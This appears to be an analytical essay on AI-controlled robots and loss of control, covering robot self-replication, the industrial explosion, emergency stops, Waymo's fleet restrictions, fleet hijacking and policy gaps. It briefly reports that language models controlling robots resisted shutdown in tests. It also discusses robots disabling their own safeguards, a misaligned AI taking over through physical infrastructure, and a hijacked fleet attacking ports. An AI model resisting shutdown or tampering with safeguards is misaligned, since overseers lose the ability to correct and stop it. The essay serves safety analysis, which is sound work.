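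Several companies advertise robots that build robots. *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes a plant in Liuzhou that began production in September. UBTECH's robots unload, stack and carry materials there. Final assembly uses robot arms, rotating tables and power-assist manipulators. These manipulators normally help a person lift heavy objects, so people probably still work on the line. UBTECH says the plant can make one robot every ten minutes and 10,000 a year. At that speed, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours, or one eight-hour shift a day for 208 days. That schedule fits a factory that closes when its workers go home, although a shortage of parts or orders could also explain it.

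Another Chinese line, which opened in Foshan in 2026, was billed as fully automated, but the industry blog Xpert.Digital reports that people there wire the sensitive electronics by hand and clamp finished robots into the test equipment. Figure now makes a humanoid every hour, and just over 80% pass the final test the first time. The rest need further work, which is harder to automate than assembly because the faults differ from robot to robot.

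### When a robot population grows

Suppose a robot lasts L months, and replacing it takes T months of robot labour, counting all the work from mining the metal to maintaining the factory. A robot can then build L/T others during its life. The population can grow only if L is greater than T, and it shrinks if L is smaller.

With T = 12 and L = 36, each robot can build three others before it wears out. A group of 36 robots would build three a month and lose one. If robots are equally likely to fail at any age, the monthly growth rate is

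g = 1/T − 1/L = 1/12 − 1/36 = 1/18

and the population doubles every 18 × ln 2, or about 12.5 months.

| Labour to replace a robot (T) | Lifespan (L) | What happens to the population |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9 months | Halves every 25 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | Stays the same |
| 12 months | 18 months | Doubles every 25 months |
| 12 months | 36 months | Doubles every 12.5 months |
| 12 months | 120 months | Doubles every 9 months |
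| 6 months | 36 months | Doubles every 5 months |

Making robots last longer speeds up growth a lot when they barely replace themselves, but much less after that. Even robots that never wore out would take more than eight months to double if T stayed at 12. The table also assumes that robots only make more robots. With T = 12 and L = 36, they would have to spend a third of their time on replacements to keep their numbers steady.

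Now suppose every robot needs one chip that the robots can't make. If people supply 1,000 chips a month, the population levels off at 36,000, because at that size 1,000 robots wear out each month. More robot labour doesn't raise that limit. If the supply stops and there is no stockpile, the population halves every 25 months, even though each robot still has enough time to build three others.

Salvage could greatly slow the decline. If the robots could recover a working chip from nine out of ten worn-out robots, their numbers would halve only about every 21 years. One missing part is therefore enough to prevent growth, but it may not reduce their numbers quickly. How much this protects us depends on how long the part lasts and how many spares there are.

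### The industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. If robot factories could build more and better robot factories, growth would feed on itself. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to start later than the "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research, and to be slower, because a complex factory takes longer to build than an AI model takes to train. They divide it into three phases:

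1. **AI-directed human labour.** People do the physical work, and AI directs them through cameras and microphones. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better workers would double output, better-run companies would triple it, and people moving out of office jobs would double it again. Together that is roughly a tenfold increase.
2. **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Robots and other machines replace human workers. A single robot probably couldn't copy itself, but a network of factories could, with some making parts for the machines that others use.
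3. **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build things. Small things tend to reproduce faster: fruit flies can double their numbers in days, while rats take about six weeks.

The first phase needs no new robots, so it could begin soon after AI becomes capable enough. For the second phase, they use two methods to estimate how long the first doubling would take. One compares the value of the equipment and buildings in US manufacturing with the sector's annual output. The ratio is about two to one, which suggests a doubling time of two years, and they think better management by AI could cut that to about one year.

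The other estimate assumes humanoids that cost $100,000 and do as much work in a year as six people earning $40,000 each. Each robot would pay for itself in five months. But new robots need new factories, which take much longer to pay for, so this estimate is also about a year. Overall, Davidson and Hadshar expect the first doublings to take "a few years".

Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. If the first doublings took two years each and the growth rate doubled after every three, the first three doublings would take six years, the next three would take three years, and the three after that would take 18 months. By then there would be 512 times as many robots. They think faster growth would let a misaligned AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to a takeover rely on new physical infrastructure.

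### The estimate from input-output tables

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, makes a more detailed estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), using US government tables of what each industry buys from every other. For example, the entry for aluminium smelting might list electricity and ore, and the entry for aircraft might list aluminium. The latest detailed tables cover 402 industries in 2017. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds.

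Binder replaces human workers with robots and computer chips, which then become one more thing for the economy to make. The next step is to find the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together, using a method from the mathematician John von Neumann. In simplified form, the condition is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists how much each industry produces. A is what the industries use up in production, D is what they need to replace worn-out equipment, B is the equipment and buildings they need for each unit of output, and g is the growth rate. Everything the economy makes goes into running, repairing or expanding it. The answer is the highest g for which some mix of industries satisfies the equation.

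Suppose an economy has only one industry, and out of every $100 of output, $50 goes on inputs and $10 on replacing worn-out equipment. That leaves $40 for expansion. If it takes $60 worth of equipment to produce $100 a year, the industry can grow by 40/60, or two-thirds, per year, and it doubles in about 12.5 months. These numbers are invented, but Binder's calculation from the real tables also has output doubling roughly every year. Doubling still takes well under two years after allowing for the time it takes to build things. If people consumed half the output, it would take 20 months.

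Today's economy grows much more slowly because there would be nobody to staff the extra factories. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out.

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot doing the job of a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. But UBTECH described its latest Walker S2 in January 2026 as at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to MERICS, a German research institute. Even so, making robots and chips ten times as expensive would barely change Binder's growth rate, since most of what the economy has to copy is factories, power stations and other equipment.

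The estimate assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work that people do, including controlling robots, and that raw materials don't become harder to extract. It also assumes that production methods stay as they were in 2017, which Binder considers cautious because those methods suit human workers. Most importantly, it assumes that robots can do every job in the industries concerned. The calculation therefore shows how fast an economy without human workers could grow, but not whether or when such an economy will exist.

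Measuring inputs in dollars can also hide how much a factory depends on them. A factory may stop without a special lubricant that only one supplier can make, even if the lubricant is only 0.01% of its budget.

### Objections to explosive growth

Supply chains are an obvious early problem. Figure calls the lack of a mature supply chain for humanoids one of its biggest hurdles, and had to design almost the whole robot from scratch. Boston Dynamics is trying to avoid this by designing Atlas's components to suit car suppliers. Binder also expects a slow start, because today's economy makes few of the machines needed. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double, and another two to double again.

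Raw materials seem less of an obstacle. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would do little to slow growth. Binder expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold, and thinks replacing fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

Some jobs may still need people, but Binder argues that if people had to do one task in 20, everyone whose job had disappeared could do those tasks, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is optimistic if the remaining tasks need rare skills. Davidson and Hadshar concede that one kind of equipment could also hold back everything else if it doesn't get cheaper with experience and nothing can replace it.

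But Binder's answer is about growth, not survival. An economy that needed people for one task in 20 could become enormous and still stop if they all disappeared. An industrial explosion could therefore give AI a great deal of physical power (premise 2) well before AI met Ajeya Cotra's standard for self-sufficiency.

Demand might run out too. Binder replies that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But if output doubles every year, it grows tenfold in about three years and four months. Growth beyond that would need another reason, such as new products or competition between countries. Military competition seems the most likely to continue after people have everything they want.

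Governments could also forbid the robots. Binder thinks a ban would be very hard to sustain, because a country that allowed them would soon be far richer than its neighbours: "Someone would say yes." This is a good argument against a permanent ban by a few countries, but a weaker one against a delay, since a country that said yes would still need advanced chips, which only a few companies can make.

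### How far the loop is from closing

A closed loop would need machines that could do all six kinds of work for each other, including for the machines that do the repairs. The demonstrations so far come from different companies and robots, and they would be hard to combine. Atlas can change its battery but isn't known to be able to change its own arm, and the switches that Microsoft's robots can reconnect still have to be made by other means. The gap is widest for parts and materials, because robots would have to replace the workers at a factory's hundreds of suppliers and at the companies that supply them.

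Nobody seems to have published good values for T and L, even for a single humanoid. Figure tests each new robot with squats, shoulder presses and jogging, repeated thousands of times, to catch early failures, but a robot that made 10,000 movements a day for three years would make about 11 million. We won't know whether L is greater than T, even when people supply all the parts, until companies release records of robots that have worked that long, including the hours people spent repairing them.

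## Stopping one robot and stopping a fleet

A body can strengthen or weaken premise 3, that people cannot stop or correct a system in time. People can end most computer programs at any moment without hurting anyone, whereas stopping a robot at the wrong moment can injure someone. But a robot can't send a copy of itself abroad over the internet. As long as people do the repairs, they could also stop a fleet by refusing to do them, but that would take months, and in an emergency someone has to stop a machine within seconds.

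### What counts as a safe state

A safe state is one in which a machine can stay without serious risk to anyone. For most factory machines, that means standing still with the power off. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, explain that an ordinary emergency stop disconnects the motors, using two switches in case one sticks. In the system they use for comparison, those switches have a calculated rate of one dangerous failure in about 79,000 years of continuous operation. Once stopped, the machine needs no electricity or software to stay that way.

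A driverless car that lost power might stop in the middle of a motorway, so its safe state is parked at the roadside. A drone needs power until it lands. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), gives an order of priorities for a malfunctioning robot: avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, then go somewhere safe to wait for repair. A drone with nowhere to land would have to crash where it would do the least harm.

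| Machine | Safe state | If the power fails first |
|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | Still, with the power off | It stops |
| Driverless car | At the roadside | It rolls to a halt, possibly in a traffic lane |
| Drone | On the ground, away from people | It falls |
| Walking humanoid | Standing in balance | It falls |

The safe state also depends on the task. An arm may be safe to power off while it stacks boxes but not while it lifts a patient, because it might drop the patient or leave them hanging in the air.

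### Stopping a walking robot

A humanoid needs working motors and software to stand still. Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a factory safety system around a Unitree G1 humanoid that carried small cubes in a 3 by 1.5 metre workspace. A light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone walking through, guarded the open side. If someone broke a beam or pressed the emergency button, a safety controller sent a stop command by radio, and the robot had to halt without toppling.

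They put the longest delay between breaking a beam and standing still at about 1.1 seconds, most of which is the robot's own stopping time. An international standard gives the minimum distance between the curtain and the danger as

S = K · T + C

Here K is a person's walking speed, 1.6 metres per second, T is the total stopping time, and C allows for how far someone can reach in before the beams detect them. With T at 1.1 seconds, the distance is at least 1.76 metres, which is longer than the shorter side of the robot's workspace. The robot might also be walking towards the person, so the designers have to limit its speed and where it goes.

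Whether a stop is safe also depends on when it happens. A humanoid in mid-step has to put its foot down before it can stand still, and braking too hard can tip it over. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), Sun, Pan and colleagues simulated a G1 picking an object off a conveyor cart, carrying it and putting it down. They triggered emergency stops at moments spread evenly through the task, and about 28% ended in a fall or a collision. Stops during walking were mostly safe, but stops during picking and placing often failed, typically when the legs were still and the arms hit something while moving to the stopping pose.

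Sun and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict whether a stop would be safe, so that the robot could stop before reaching a position where stopping was dangerous. At a cautious setting, the network flagged 99.4% of the unsafe moments but also 38% of the safe ones. In a task where 28% of moments are unsafe, it would raise an alarm more than half the time, and about half of its alarms would be false. A factory operator would be tempted to choose a less cautious setting.

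When a humanoid robot is told to stop, a controlled fall is sometimes better than trying to stay upright. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes a system that chooses between the two when the command arrives. In simulation, it brought the robot to a safe standing stop from 96.4% of nearly 180,000 starting positions. ISO, the international standards body, is writing safety requirements for self-balancing industrial robots, but in June 2026 they were still a committee draft.

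For loss of control, the most important difference is that a factory arm stops when it loses power, whatever its software does, while the humanoid stops only if its own computer receives the command and its balancing software carries it out. This dependence is why Ding and colleagues say that nobody can yet certify the whole system. Such a stop may protect a worker who steps into the workspace, but it offers much less protection if the software on that computer is the problem.

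Designers could reduce this weakness by keeping the balancing software separate from the large model. A humanoid doesn't need a large model to stand still, so an emergency stop could disconnect it and leave a small, well-tested controller running. Sun and colleagues already use one controller for the task and another for the stop. The separation would have to be physical, because a large model that could rewrite the small controller could also prevent the stop.

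### Actions without a network or an undo button

Cutting a robot's network connection stops it only if its computing runs elsewhere or its designers programmed it to stop when it loses contact. The Siemens robot was programmed to do this. Ding and colleagues interrupted its connection in four ways, three times each, and it came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds every time. With only twelve trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 22%.

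A robot with enough computing on board could also keep working without a network. This is useful for a driverless car, which shouldn't have to stop in every tunnel, but a stop command may never reach a robot that is offline. Alt and colleagues point out that keeping robots permanently connected is also risky, because the connection gives attackers a way in and can carry private information out of people's homes.

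Software operators can often undo a mistake by restoring a backup. A robot's developers can restore an earlier version of its model too, but that won't undo physical effects such as an acid spill. Operators can also make many software actions wait until a person approves them, but a car travelling at 108 km/h would cover 150 metres while a person took five seconds to review its next move.

Automatic monitoring is faster but has a similar problem. Alt and colleagues argue that it must become much more efficient before it can work inside robots' rapid control loops. A legged robot needs about 83 commands a second to balance, so a monitor that takes half a second is about 40 commands behind. It could still review the robot's plan before the robot starts, but the danger may be in how the robot carries it out.

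### Robots that can reach their own hardware

Unlike a program, a robot with hands might be able to plug itself back in. Alt and colleagues worry that robots will alter their own bodies to remove safeguards or to earn reward without doing their work. Some alterations would take little skill, such as sticking tape over a camera or wedging a guard open. Replacing a circuit board would take more dexterity than most robots have in 2026.

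A robot might have an instrumental reason to prevent its shutdown, and in some tests language models controlling robots have resisted shutdown even when instructed to allow it. A robot might also disable a safeguard without aiming to avoid shutdown. For example, a maintenance robot told to clear whatever was slowing a production line could remove a safety guard that slowed the line.

Designers can protect a wired robot arm's power switch by putting it in a locked cabinet beyond the arm's reach. That doesn't work for a robot that carries its own battery, because the cut-off has to be on its body. Even if the robot can't reach a switch on its own back, another robot probably can.

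Running the power through the safety part gives partial protection, because removing the part then cuts the power. A robot could still bypass the part with a piece of wire, but it would need to understand the circuit and work fairly precisely. On a humanoid, the same design could also cause a fall whenever the part failed. Hardware safeguards are therefore hardest to rely on in general-purpose robots, which need them most, and easiest in machines that have no way to tamper with them, such as robot vacuum cleaners.

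### Why a body can make containment easier

Despite these difficulties, a robot may be easier to stop than software that has escaped onto computers people don't control. Such software is very hard to stop, and many of the reasons don't apply to a robot, because it has a body.

A robot has a physical location, which makes it easier to find than a software agent. A runaway humanoid in a car park would be easy to notice, whereas a software agent could be running under a false name on a rented server in another country, and its developers might not know it exists. Most ground robots are also slow and fragile enough for people to stop without special technology. Someone could shut a door, throw a net over the robot or let it try to use stairs, where it might fall.

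A robot also has to recharge. A legged robot with a two-hour battery that walks at 5 km/h can go at most 10 km from its last charge. If people turn off the chargers it can reach, they only have to keep out of its way until its battery runs out. Software on a server has no comparable limit as long as somebody pays for the hosting.

The biggest difference between escaped software agents and escaped robots is how easily they can be copied. A one-terabyte model could be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes, while copying a robot takes a factory. People therefore have to be more thorough when stopping software. If they find and stop 99% of 1,000 escaped software agents, the other ten can copy themselves onto whatever computers they can get, and there may soon be 1,000 again. Ten robots left from an escaped fleet of 1,000 couldn't rebuild their numbers without a factory.

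Vermeer and colleagues provide some support for this side. Weak hardware limits what even a very capable system can do, and they note that a hacked Roomba can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. They also note that a robot without the computing power to run a large model is probably less useful to an attacker who has such a model.

Catching a robot doesn't necessarily stop the AI that controls it. If the model runs on a server, it may go on controlling thousands of other robots. People would then have to stop the software as well as the machines.

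| System | Is it easier to stop than escaped software? |
|---|---|
| Arm bolted to a factory floor | Yes. It can't leave, and people control its power supply |
| One humanoid with a two-hour battery | Usually, though stopping it may make it fall |
| One driverless car | Yes within a day or so, but it can do a lot of damage before then |
| Small drones with computing on board | Not while they are in the air, but they soon have to land |
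| A large fleet run from servers | Only if people still control the servers |

Which side is right also depends on how much time people have. In the first few seconds, a program on a computer they control is the easiest thing to stop, and a drone above a crowd is among the hardest. After a few days, the drone is on the ground with a flat battery, but a program that escaped in those first seconds could still be running. Alt and colleagues' concern is therefore strongest for fast machines and large fleets, while the containment argument is strongest for small numbers of slow ground robots. Waiting would help less if robots could charge and repair each other without people.

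### How Waymo took its cars off the freeways

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, is the clearest recent case of a company restricting its whole fleet. In November 2026, three of its cars drove into a construction zone on a closed stretch of Route 101 south of San Francisco. A day later, another tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

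California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, finding that its driverless freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Claims Journal, *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV*, 2026). The halt was Waymo's second on California freeways that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). By 17 November, the company had stopped freeway driving nationwide. It had previously allowed it in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The cars continued to serve city streets.

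Waymo then filed two recalls, which appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. One was for driving in closed freeway lanes. Rivers reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. The company was still working on a fix at the end of the month and kept the cars off freeways in the meantime.

The other recall was about people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions, but something then briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall. An officer can control a car with hand signals only while the car can detect them.

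Waymo could change where its 4,488 cars went without collecting them, which is good evidence that a company can restrict a fleet quickly. But correcting how the cars drove was much harder than keeping them off certain roads. Waymo had already recalled thousands of them in June to stop them entering construction zones, after regulators counted 13 cases in April and May. Federal investigators are looking into whether an earlier update failed to stop the cars passing school buses with flashing lights, because most of the violations came after it.

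Premise 3 is about stopping or correcting a system, and Waymo did better at stopping its cars than at correcting them. Keeping the cars off freeways was an acceptable substitute for correcting them because passengers had other ways to travel. The cars also had no aim that conflicted with the restriction, so we can't tell from this case whether the restriction would have worked on a misaligned fleet.

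According to Sierra Daily News, California also lets local emergency officials declare an area off limits to driverless cars, which means cars inside must leave and no others may enter. The officials send the order to the company, so it works only if the company still controls its cars.

### A hijacked fleet

An attacker who took over a company's update system could send harmful instructions to every robot at once. The attacker could be a person, a group, a state or a misaligned AI. This particularly worries Vermeer and colleagues, who warn that a single software update could put millions of robots under hostile control, and that there are far more robots than officials to oversee them. They compare a hijacked robot to an insider, such as an employee who has keys to the building and whom nobody suspects.

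They describe harms that grow with the attacker's resources:

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Stalking and extortion | Occasional assaults | A mass-casualty attack | Not listed |
| Organised group | Threats against opponents | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty attacks |
| Hostile state | Threats against leaders and their families | A continuing campaign | An insurgency | General warfare |

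The paper's most detailed scenario is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to some of the hundreds of oil and gas tanks in the area. Other vehicles block the roads to emergency services, and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work nearby, and the attack would disrupt a third of the country's container shipping capacity. People would then stop trusting robots, but there might be too few trained workers to do the repairs without them.

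The scenario is useful for finding weak points, but Vermeer and colleagues don't estimate how likely such an attack is. Somebody would still have to obtain the explosives and get them onto the robots. The count of robots also includes drones, many of which are presumably too small to carry much. Vermeer and colleagues think the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce the risks if companies applied them properly. They also propose restricting the most dangerous combinations of abilities.

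The risk depends heavily on how much the robots have in common. Suppose the port attack needs four kinds of machine from four companies, and an attacker has a 10% chance of taking over each company's fleet. If those chances are independent, the chance of taking over all four is 1 in 10,000. If all four companies use the same model or update service, one break-in could be enough, and the chance could be as high as 1 in 10. Variety among robots therefore protects people much as needing several human accomplices does. The spread of general-purpose models across many kinds of robot could reduce that variety.

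Regaining control could be slow. A competent attacker would block further updates, so the company could no longer reach its robots the way Waymo did. Alt and colleagues note that people might then have to intervene physically in many warehouses, hospitals and homes. If 500 technicians each visited ten homes a day, reaching 100,000 household robots would take 20 days. Owners could switch off many of the robots if warned in time, and most of the others would run out of charge. That would limit a long campaign, but an attack like the one on the ports might be over within an hour.

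### Armies that can't refuse

A fleet's owner can misuse it without having to hijack it. Alt and colleagues argue that automating an army would weaken the last check on a coup, the need for individual soldiers to support it. As machines take over giving and carrying out orders, the number of people who have to agree could fall from thousands to a few at the top.

The human-intermediary argument also applies to coups, but soldiers can do more than refuse to take part. They can also warn the government or fight for the other side. An army of machines would do neither unless its designers had prepared it to, and the people planning the coup might be able to change its software beforehand. A misaligned AI that had taken over the command system would benefit in the same way.

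A fleet-wide off switch could make a coup easier. If a few commanders held the only switch, they could disable whichever units might oppose them. The same switch would be valuable if the robots were out of control, so keeping robots easy to stop can conflict with keeping anyone from having too much power over them. Requiring several independent people to approve a shutdown would help prevent a coup, but it would slow down an emergency stop.

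The argument assumes an army far more automated than any in 2026. Even in such an army, people might still charge, arm and repair the machines, and they could refuse to. But their refusal would take effect more slowly than a soldier's. If a mechanic stopped work on the morning of a coup, machines that were already charged and in the streets might keep running until the coup was over.

### When switching off costs too much

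People can also lose the ability to stop a fleet without anyone taking it from them. Alt and colleagues describe how warehouses and ports have already changed to suit machines, and expect the same elsewhere. As robots take over a job, people forget how to do it, and eventually how to supervise or repair the robots. Alt and colleagues compare this to cities that spent decades building for cars and now find the change very hard to reverse.

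A simple calculation shows why this matters for safety. Suppose a city suspects that somebody has hijacked its delivery robots. If so, they will cause $1 billion of damage unless the city switches them off. Switching them off costs C dollars in lost deliveries, and p is the probability that the suspicion is correct. Comparing only the expected costs, the city should switch them off if

p × $1 billion > C

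If people can easily take over the deliveries, C might be $10 million, and a 1% suspicion is enough to justify stopping the fleet. If nobody else can deliver food and medicine any more, C might be $500 million, and the city should wait until it is at least 50% sure. The city will then use the switch much later, even though the robots are no more dangerous and the switch works just as well.

A company would tend to wait even longer than the city before stopping its fleet, because stopping for a false alarm would immediately cost it money, while the damage from a real hijacking might fall mostly on others. In a hospital, switching off robots could itself kill patients, so even someone who cared only about safety might hesitate.

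Dependence doesn't have to reach this point. A hospital could keep enough trained staff to work without its robots for a few days, and occasionally test whether they can. But the staff would cost money every year and seem unnecessary in most years, and the better the robots worked, the harder the expense would be to justify.

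## Proposed limits on robots and what each would prevent

Limits on robots are easier to impose before people depend on the machines. Vermeer and colleagues therefore want governments to act now, while robot designs and standards are still easy to change. Most of the limits under discussion would reduce the damage a robot can do (premise 2) or make it easier to stop (premise 3). Few would change what an AI system pursues (premise 1), and hardly any would keep AI dependent on people (premise 4).

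### RAND's restrictions

Vermeer and colleagues list nine policies for mobile robots as examples, not recommendations. The most drastic would ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, from the software that controls robots. A delivery robot could still use a narrower AI to find a way around roadworks. The ban would weaken premise 2, because a misaligned general system would have no robot of its own to act through. It might also weaken premise 1, because a system that can only plan routes can't plan to escape human control.

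However, the policy would let an AGI design the narrower controller, as long as a person authorised and supervised the work. The controller may be a neural network with billions of parameters, and nobody can reliably find a hidden behaviour by inspecting those parameters. A misaligned AGI could therefore build in a harmful behaviour, and the person might approve the controller if tests missed it.

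Of two other proposed policies, one would stop robots from receiving wireless signals except from authorised sources, and the other would allow software updates only while a robot is plugged into an authorised charging station. Together they would make it much harder to hijack a moving robot by radio. They wouldn't stop an attacker who controlled the company's update server, because the stations would pass on the attacker's software, but they would slow the attack. If 100,000 robots each plugged in once every four hours, at evenly spaced times, a malicious update would reach 12,500 of them in the first half hour. If the company noticed by then and shut down the stations, the other 87,500 would be unaffected.

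Remote safe shutdown addresses premise 3 directly. Every robot would have a receiver that let authorised people send it somewhere safe and stop it. The receiver needs a radio link, so the wireless ban would have to allow an exception, and attackers would target that link. They could do much less with a link that carried only a stop command than with one that could steer the robot. But Vermeer and colleagues also want authorised people to be able to direct robots away from hazards, which requires a link that can steer.

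They also borrow the cybersecurity principle of least functionality, under which a robot should have only the hardware and software its job needs. A floor cleaner doesn't need arms, and most robots don't need enough onboard computing power to run a large model. This mainly weakens premise 2, but a robot without hands also can't disable its own off switch or repair other robots. Limits built into the hardware also still work after somebody has replaced the software.

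Vermeer and colleagues suggest that governments could ban operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials without human involvement, unless the benefits justify the risk. This would prevent the full automation of some of the jobs that people are most likely to refuse to do.

### What a test of the model leaves out

Many AI safety rules rely on developers to test a model before they release it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such tests become less informative as more of a system's ability comes from "non-model gains", improvements that leave the underlying model unchanged, such as more computing time for each answer, better tools, or access to restricted data. They expect bodies to become another source of such gains. A test of a chatbot's answers could show that it can describe a chemical procedure, but not whether it could carry one out with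 a pair of robot arms.

In Toropov's tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra did far better when it steered a robot's arms itself than when it chose from predefined motions. A developer who had tested only the predefined motions would have badly underestimated the model.

Goemans and colleagues discuss embodiment only briefly, and the dangers they mention are false beliefs and manipulated prompts that lead to physical accidents. But their argument also matters for premise 2, because a regulator who has seen only a model's test results doesn't know what the model could physically do in a robot. Goemans and colleagues want model developers to work with hardware manufacturers and to keep reassessing models after release. Ten models and 50 kinds of robot would make 500 combinations to test, or 6,000 a year if every model changed monthly. Regulators would probably have to test a few representative robots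 and accept that some untested combinations would behave unexpectedly.

One objection is that the underlying model still sets the limit on what a system can do. This has some merit for robots, since the success rate on XDOF's benchmark doubled when a newer model was used. Goemans and colleagues accept that testing models remains useful, but want other checks as well.

### Gaps in existing policy

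Perlo and colleagues reviewed policies in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. They found the best coverage for physical harm and privacy, and almost none for economic and social effects such as the concentration of power. Even for physical harm, they identify three gaps:

- **Certification.** A driverless car mostly stays on roads, but a general-purpose robot could enter homes, shops and schools. Laboratories that test locks and materials aren't equipped to judge its behaviour.
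- **Measurement.** There are few good tests of how safely embodied AI behaves, and no law requires companies to use them.
- **Monitoring.** Rules on watching robots after their release are vague about who should do it and what they should be able to change.

Perlo and colleagues recommend that governments require robots to pass safety tests before sale, and that manufacturers disclose how they trained each robot and where it is meant to operate. They also want robots to carry "black boxes" that record what they sensed in the minutes before an accident. These would not prevent the first accident, but they could help a company correct the rest of its fleet, which bears on premise 3. The safety tests would probably catch clumsy robots more reliably than misaligned ones, because a capable misaligned system might behave well during the test.

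Another recommendation is to settle who pays when an autonomous robot hurts someone. British law on self-driving cars offers a model. When a car is driving itself, an authorised company, usually the manufacturer or fleet operator, takes the legal responsibility a driver would have. Liability gives companies a reason to pay for safeguards, but the incentive weakens for the largest disasters, because a company worth $5 billion can't lose more than that even if its robots cause $500 billion of damage.

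Perlo and colleagues argue that a robot with a safe language model can still fail because of its other parts or how people use it. They are responding to the view that safer language models would be enough, since robots inherit many of the models' faults. They also ask whether embodied AI should be allowed to build more embodied AI, but leave the question open.

### Keeping machines dependent on people

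That question bears on premise 4, which governments could weaken by keeping AI's power supply, chip factories and robot production dependent on people, and by measuring how dependent they are. Hossaini's ban on energy harvesting and RAND's possible ban on fully autonomous production of hazardous materials would each do a small part of this. Nobody seems to have worked out a general version.

A site's dependence on people would be better measured by how long it keeps running when everyone stays away, and how many people have to return to restart it, than by the share of working hours that people provide. That share could be misleading. A factory where people do 10% of the work, all of it in the offices, might run for months without them, while one where people do 0.1% of the work might stop within a day if that work includes clearing a jam every morning. Operators could test this by emptying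 a site for a weekend and recording what fails, though a weekend would reveal only the quickest failures.

Such a drill would also produce a list of what to automate next. A company would have a commercial reason to automate the tasks on it, and a misaligned AI could use the list too. Regulators would therefore have to require companies to keep people in some jobs, as well as asking for the drill's results.

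A factory with $1 billion in annual revenue could keep 20 essential workers at $60,000 each for $1.2 million a year, or 0.12% of revenue. But Cotra's question of how many people AI needs suggests that 20 workers would offer little protection, and depending on thousands at many sites would cost correspondingly more.

### What laws and standards cover in December 2026

The EU's Machinery Regulation, passed in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027, covers many kinds of robot. According to EUbusiness, six categories of machinery will need certification by an outside body. Perlo and colleagues quote two requirements that come close to addressing loss of control. A machine must not act "beyond its defined task and movement space", and it must be possible "at all times to correct the machinery" to keep it safe. They point out that the second requirement could mean anything from steering a robot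 in real time to sending it a new model.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, now has little direct effect on robots that count as machinery. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP explains that the change exempts machinery from the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. Instead, the European Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the AI Act's rules for AI built into products won't apply until August 2028.

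The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models does address loss of control, but it applies to companies that provide models, while the machinery rules apply to companies that make machines. One company might assess whether people could lose control of a model, and another might check whether a robot could crush someone's hand. It isn't clear that either would have to assess whether people could lose control of the model and robot together, which is the gap we would expect from Goemans and colleagues' argument.

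ISO's draft standard for self-balancing robots covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It leaves out drones, household robots and robots carrying dangerous loads such as acids. Novanta, a supplier involved in the project, says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, so the standard should be ready around mid-2028. For household robots, the draft refers readers to ISO 13482, which ISO is also revising. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the proposed revision covers hazards and risk assessment but sets no limits and contains no test methods.

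China has come closest to addressing loss of control in robots. On 30 November 2026, its science ministry published ethics guidelines for developing intelligent robots. *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (温, 2026) reports that they call for people to keep final control over robots' decisions and actions, and to be able to take over, pause, adjust or stop them. Under the guidelines, developers of robots that keep learning should keep the robots' behaviour within what people can supervise, and specify which decisions need a person's confirmation. *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* (刘, 2026) adds that developers should reassess the risks after a major update, a gain in autonomy or a move to a new setting.

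The guidelines also tell developers of companion robots not to optimise for longer use or stronger emotional attachment. This is relevant to premise 1 because it limits what training may reward. It could also make it harder for a misaligned robot to recruit the person it lives with. But *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力* (谷, 2026) describes the guidelines as a reference for researchers and institutions, so they don't seem to be binding.

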